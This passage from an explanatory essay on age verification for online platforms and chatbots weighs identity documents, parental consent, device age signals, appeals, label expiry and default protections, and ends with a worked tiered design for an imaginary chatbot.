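Identity documents solve the accuracy problem for most adults. In the US survey that Rescorla and Cooper cite, only 4% to 5% of people in their twenties had no valid photo identification, about a third of the share among 18- and 19-year-olds. Trust is still an obstacle, since Lueks and colleagues report that two-thirds of Americans weren't comfortable uploading an identity document to a social media company.

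Users have good reason to worry about sending identity documents to prove their age. In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that attackers had broken into the systems of a company that handled its customer support. The attackers may have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the company had used to review appeals about age. Presumably many of these users had sent a document only because Discord had wrongly judged them too young, so the age check's errors added to the collection that leaked.

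Deleting the images quickly limits the damage from a leak. OpenAI says that Persona deletes documents and selfies within seven days of checking a ChatGPT user, and that OpenAI receives only a birth date or an estimated age. Users may also cover their identity number. PRIVO reports that New York requires platforms to delete or de-identify the information immediately after use. Platforms must still keep a record of each attempted check for at least five years, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. Leaking that record would be much less harmful than leaking passports.

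Asking a parent, by contrast, lets a minor use a feature with permission but doesn't establish the user's age. In New York, the minor must first agree to let the platform contact the parent, who must then pass an age check. That check shows only that the person is an adult, so an adult brother or a 19-year-old friend could also pass it. Parental permission doesn't help an adult whom the software mistook for a child.

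An age signal from a phone or app store spares users from proving their age to each service separately. It can be very private if the service receives only a yes or a no. In an Australian study that Lueks and colleagues cite, people of all ages were most comfortable with tokens of this kind. Rescorla and Cooper want New York to require zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that someone is over 18 without revealing their age or identity, once phones widely support them. But if a mother sets up a tablet with her own details and gives it to her young son, the tablet will produce a valid proof that its user is over 18, even though he isn't.

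### Appeals

In some countries, adults who appeal ChatGPT's age prediction may have to give Persona both a selfie and an identity document. OpenAI says the restrictions may take a short time to lift after a successful check. New York requires platforms to offer an appeal that doesn't depend on a government document. This matters because the people who most need an appeal include young-looking adults who have already failed the face check and have no identification.

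Published figures on how many adults appeal are hard to find, but the number who appeal can matter more than how quickly appeals are decided. Suppose a service wrongly restricts 100 adults for a year, 70 appeal at once, and each appeal takes 14 days. Those 70 lose 980 days of access in total, while the 30 who never appeal lose 10,950. Cutting the wait to one day would save 910 days, while persuading ten more people to appeal at once would save about 3,500, even with the 14-day wait.

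Some of those 30 may not want the missing features, in which case the mistake hardly harms them. Others may have missed the email or be unwilling to send a selfie. A service should ask a sample of restricted users why they didn't appeal before it counts a low number of appeals as evidence of accuracy.

### When labels expire

A correct "minor" label becomes wrong when the user turns 18, while a correct "adult" label stays correct for as long as the same person uses the account. If a service has labelled equal numbers of users aged 13, 14, 15, 16 and 17 and never reviews the labels, a fifth of them will be wrong after a year. New York requires platforms to let users update their status when they turn 18. OpenAI automatically moves an account out of the teen version if it has a verified birth date for the user, but a face estimate of "about 16" doesn't give a birth date. The service then has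 to decide when the label expires, and a cautious expiry date would leave some users labelled as minors for more than a year after they turn 18.

New evidence can also justify checking a label early. Under the settlement, if Meta removes a user for being under 13, it will check the ages of that user's friends, according to PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*. This seems a reasonable way to find other children, but a 12-year-old's online friends may include adults such as relatives and coaches, so a platform should check a friend's age before restricting their account.

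### Protecting everyone

A service can avoid most of these problems by giving every user the protections meant for minors. Lueks and colleagues explain that the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of data protection rules, already lets services choose between treating all users as children and finding a reliable way to identify which users are children.

In *NY SAFE for Kids Act NPRM Comments* (2025), the US privacy group EPIC proposed that platforms in New York switch off personalised feeds and night-time notifications for all users, and check someone's age only if that person asked to switch them on. Most people could then use the platform without proving their age.

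Suppose a service has 900,000 adults and 100,000 minors, and a fifth of the adults and half of the minors ask for the restricted features. If the service checked only those who ask, it would check 230,000 people instead of a million. With a false acceptance rate of 3%, it would let in 1,500 minors instead of 3,000. But minors would make up 22% of the people checked instead of 10%, and they would be the minors who most wanted to pass.

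If nobody can switch the protections off, the service needs no age classifier. This works well for features that adults would hardly miss, and quiet nights may be one. It works much less well for medical information, political discussion or legal sexual content, because it would restrict every adult to avoid misclassifying some. Companies that earn money from personalised feeds would also object, but their objection is a weaker reason to check users' ages.

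### A worked design for a chatbot

The following design combines these ideas for an imaginary chatbot with a million accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors. Its classifier estimates the probability that each account belongs to a minor, and the company has tested those estimates against verified ages. The 2% and 80% cut-offs come from the example of Chow's rule. The 20% cut-off suits milder features, for which wrongly letting a minor through is four times as bad as wrongly restricting an adult.

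| Chance of being a minor | Accounts | Minors among them | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 700,000 | 5,000 | Adult version |
| 2% to 20% | 170,000 | 13,000 | Adult version, with graphic and sexual roleplay off until the user passes a check |
| 20% to 80% | 70,000 | 28,000 | Teen version, with an invitation to take a check |
| Over 80% | 60,000 | 54,000 | Teen version, with a link to appeal |

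A new account has no activity to score, so its probability of belonging to a minor is the share of minors among new accounts. If that share is 10%, the account starts in the second band. A user who writes "I'm 13" moves to the third band at once, and can leave it by passing a check. The chatbot still answers questions about health, schoolwork and the news in every band, with more care in the teen version.

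The service asks users in the second band for proof of age only if they request the roleplay features. Anyone taking a check or appealing can use a signal from their phone, a document, or a face scan with a challenge age of 25 and a limit of three attempts. An outside company does the check, returns a yes or a no, and deletes the images the same day. If all of these methods fail, a member of staff considers other evidence, such as confirmation from a bank, and decides within three days. After a successful appeal, the service stops predicting the user's age and informs the language model that the user is an adult. The service rescores unverified accounts every month, so nobody stays in the teen version because of an old score.

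Suppose half of the adults in the teen version take a check and 90% of them pass, while 30% of the minors there take one and 3% of those pass. Then 2.9% of all adults are still in the teen version, and 18.7% of all minors are outside it. That 18.7% is high, but most of those minors are in the second band. If the second band's users take checks at the same rates, only 5.9% of all minors can use graphic or sexual roleplay. A company that thought the other differences between the versions were serious would have to lower the 20% cut-off, which would restrict more adults.

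To find out whether the real system performs like this, the company would regularly verify the ages of a random sample of users, as suggested earlier, and ask them their sex, ethnicity and any disability. For each group and each year of age near 18, it would log:

- the share of minors who can use each restricted feature after all checks and appeals
- the share of adults who can't use a feature they asked for
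- the share of people who start a check and get no answer or give up
- the number of days between a wrong restriction and its correction.

Measuring a rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 verified adults in each group. For small groups, the company would therefore have to recruit extra volunteers or pool several months of results.
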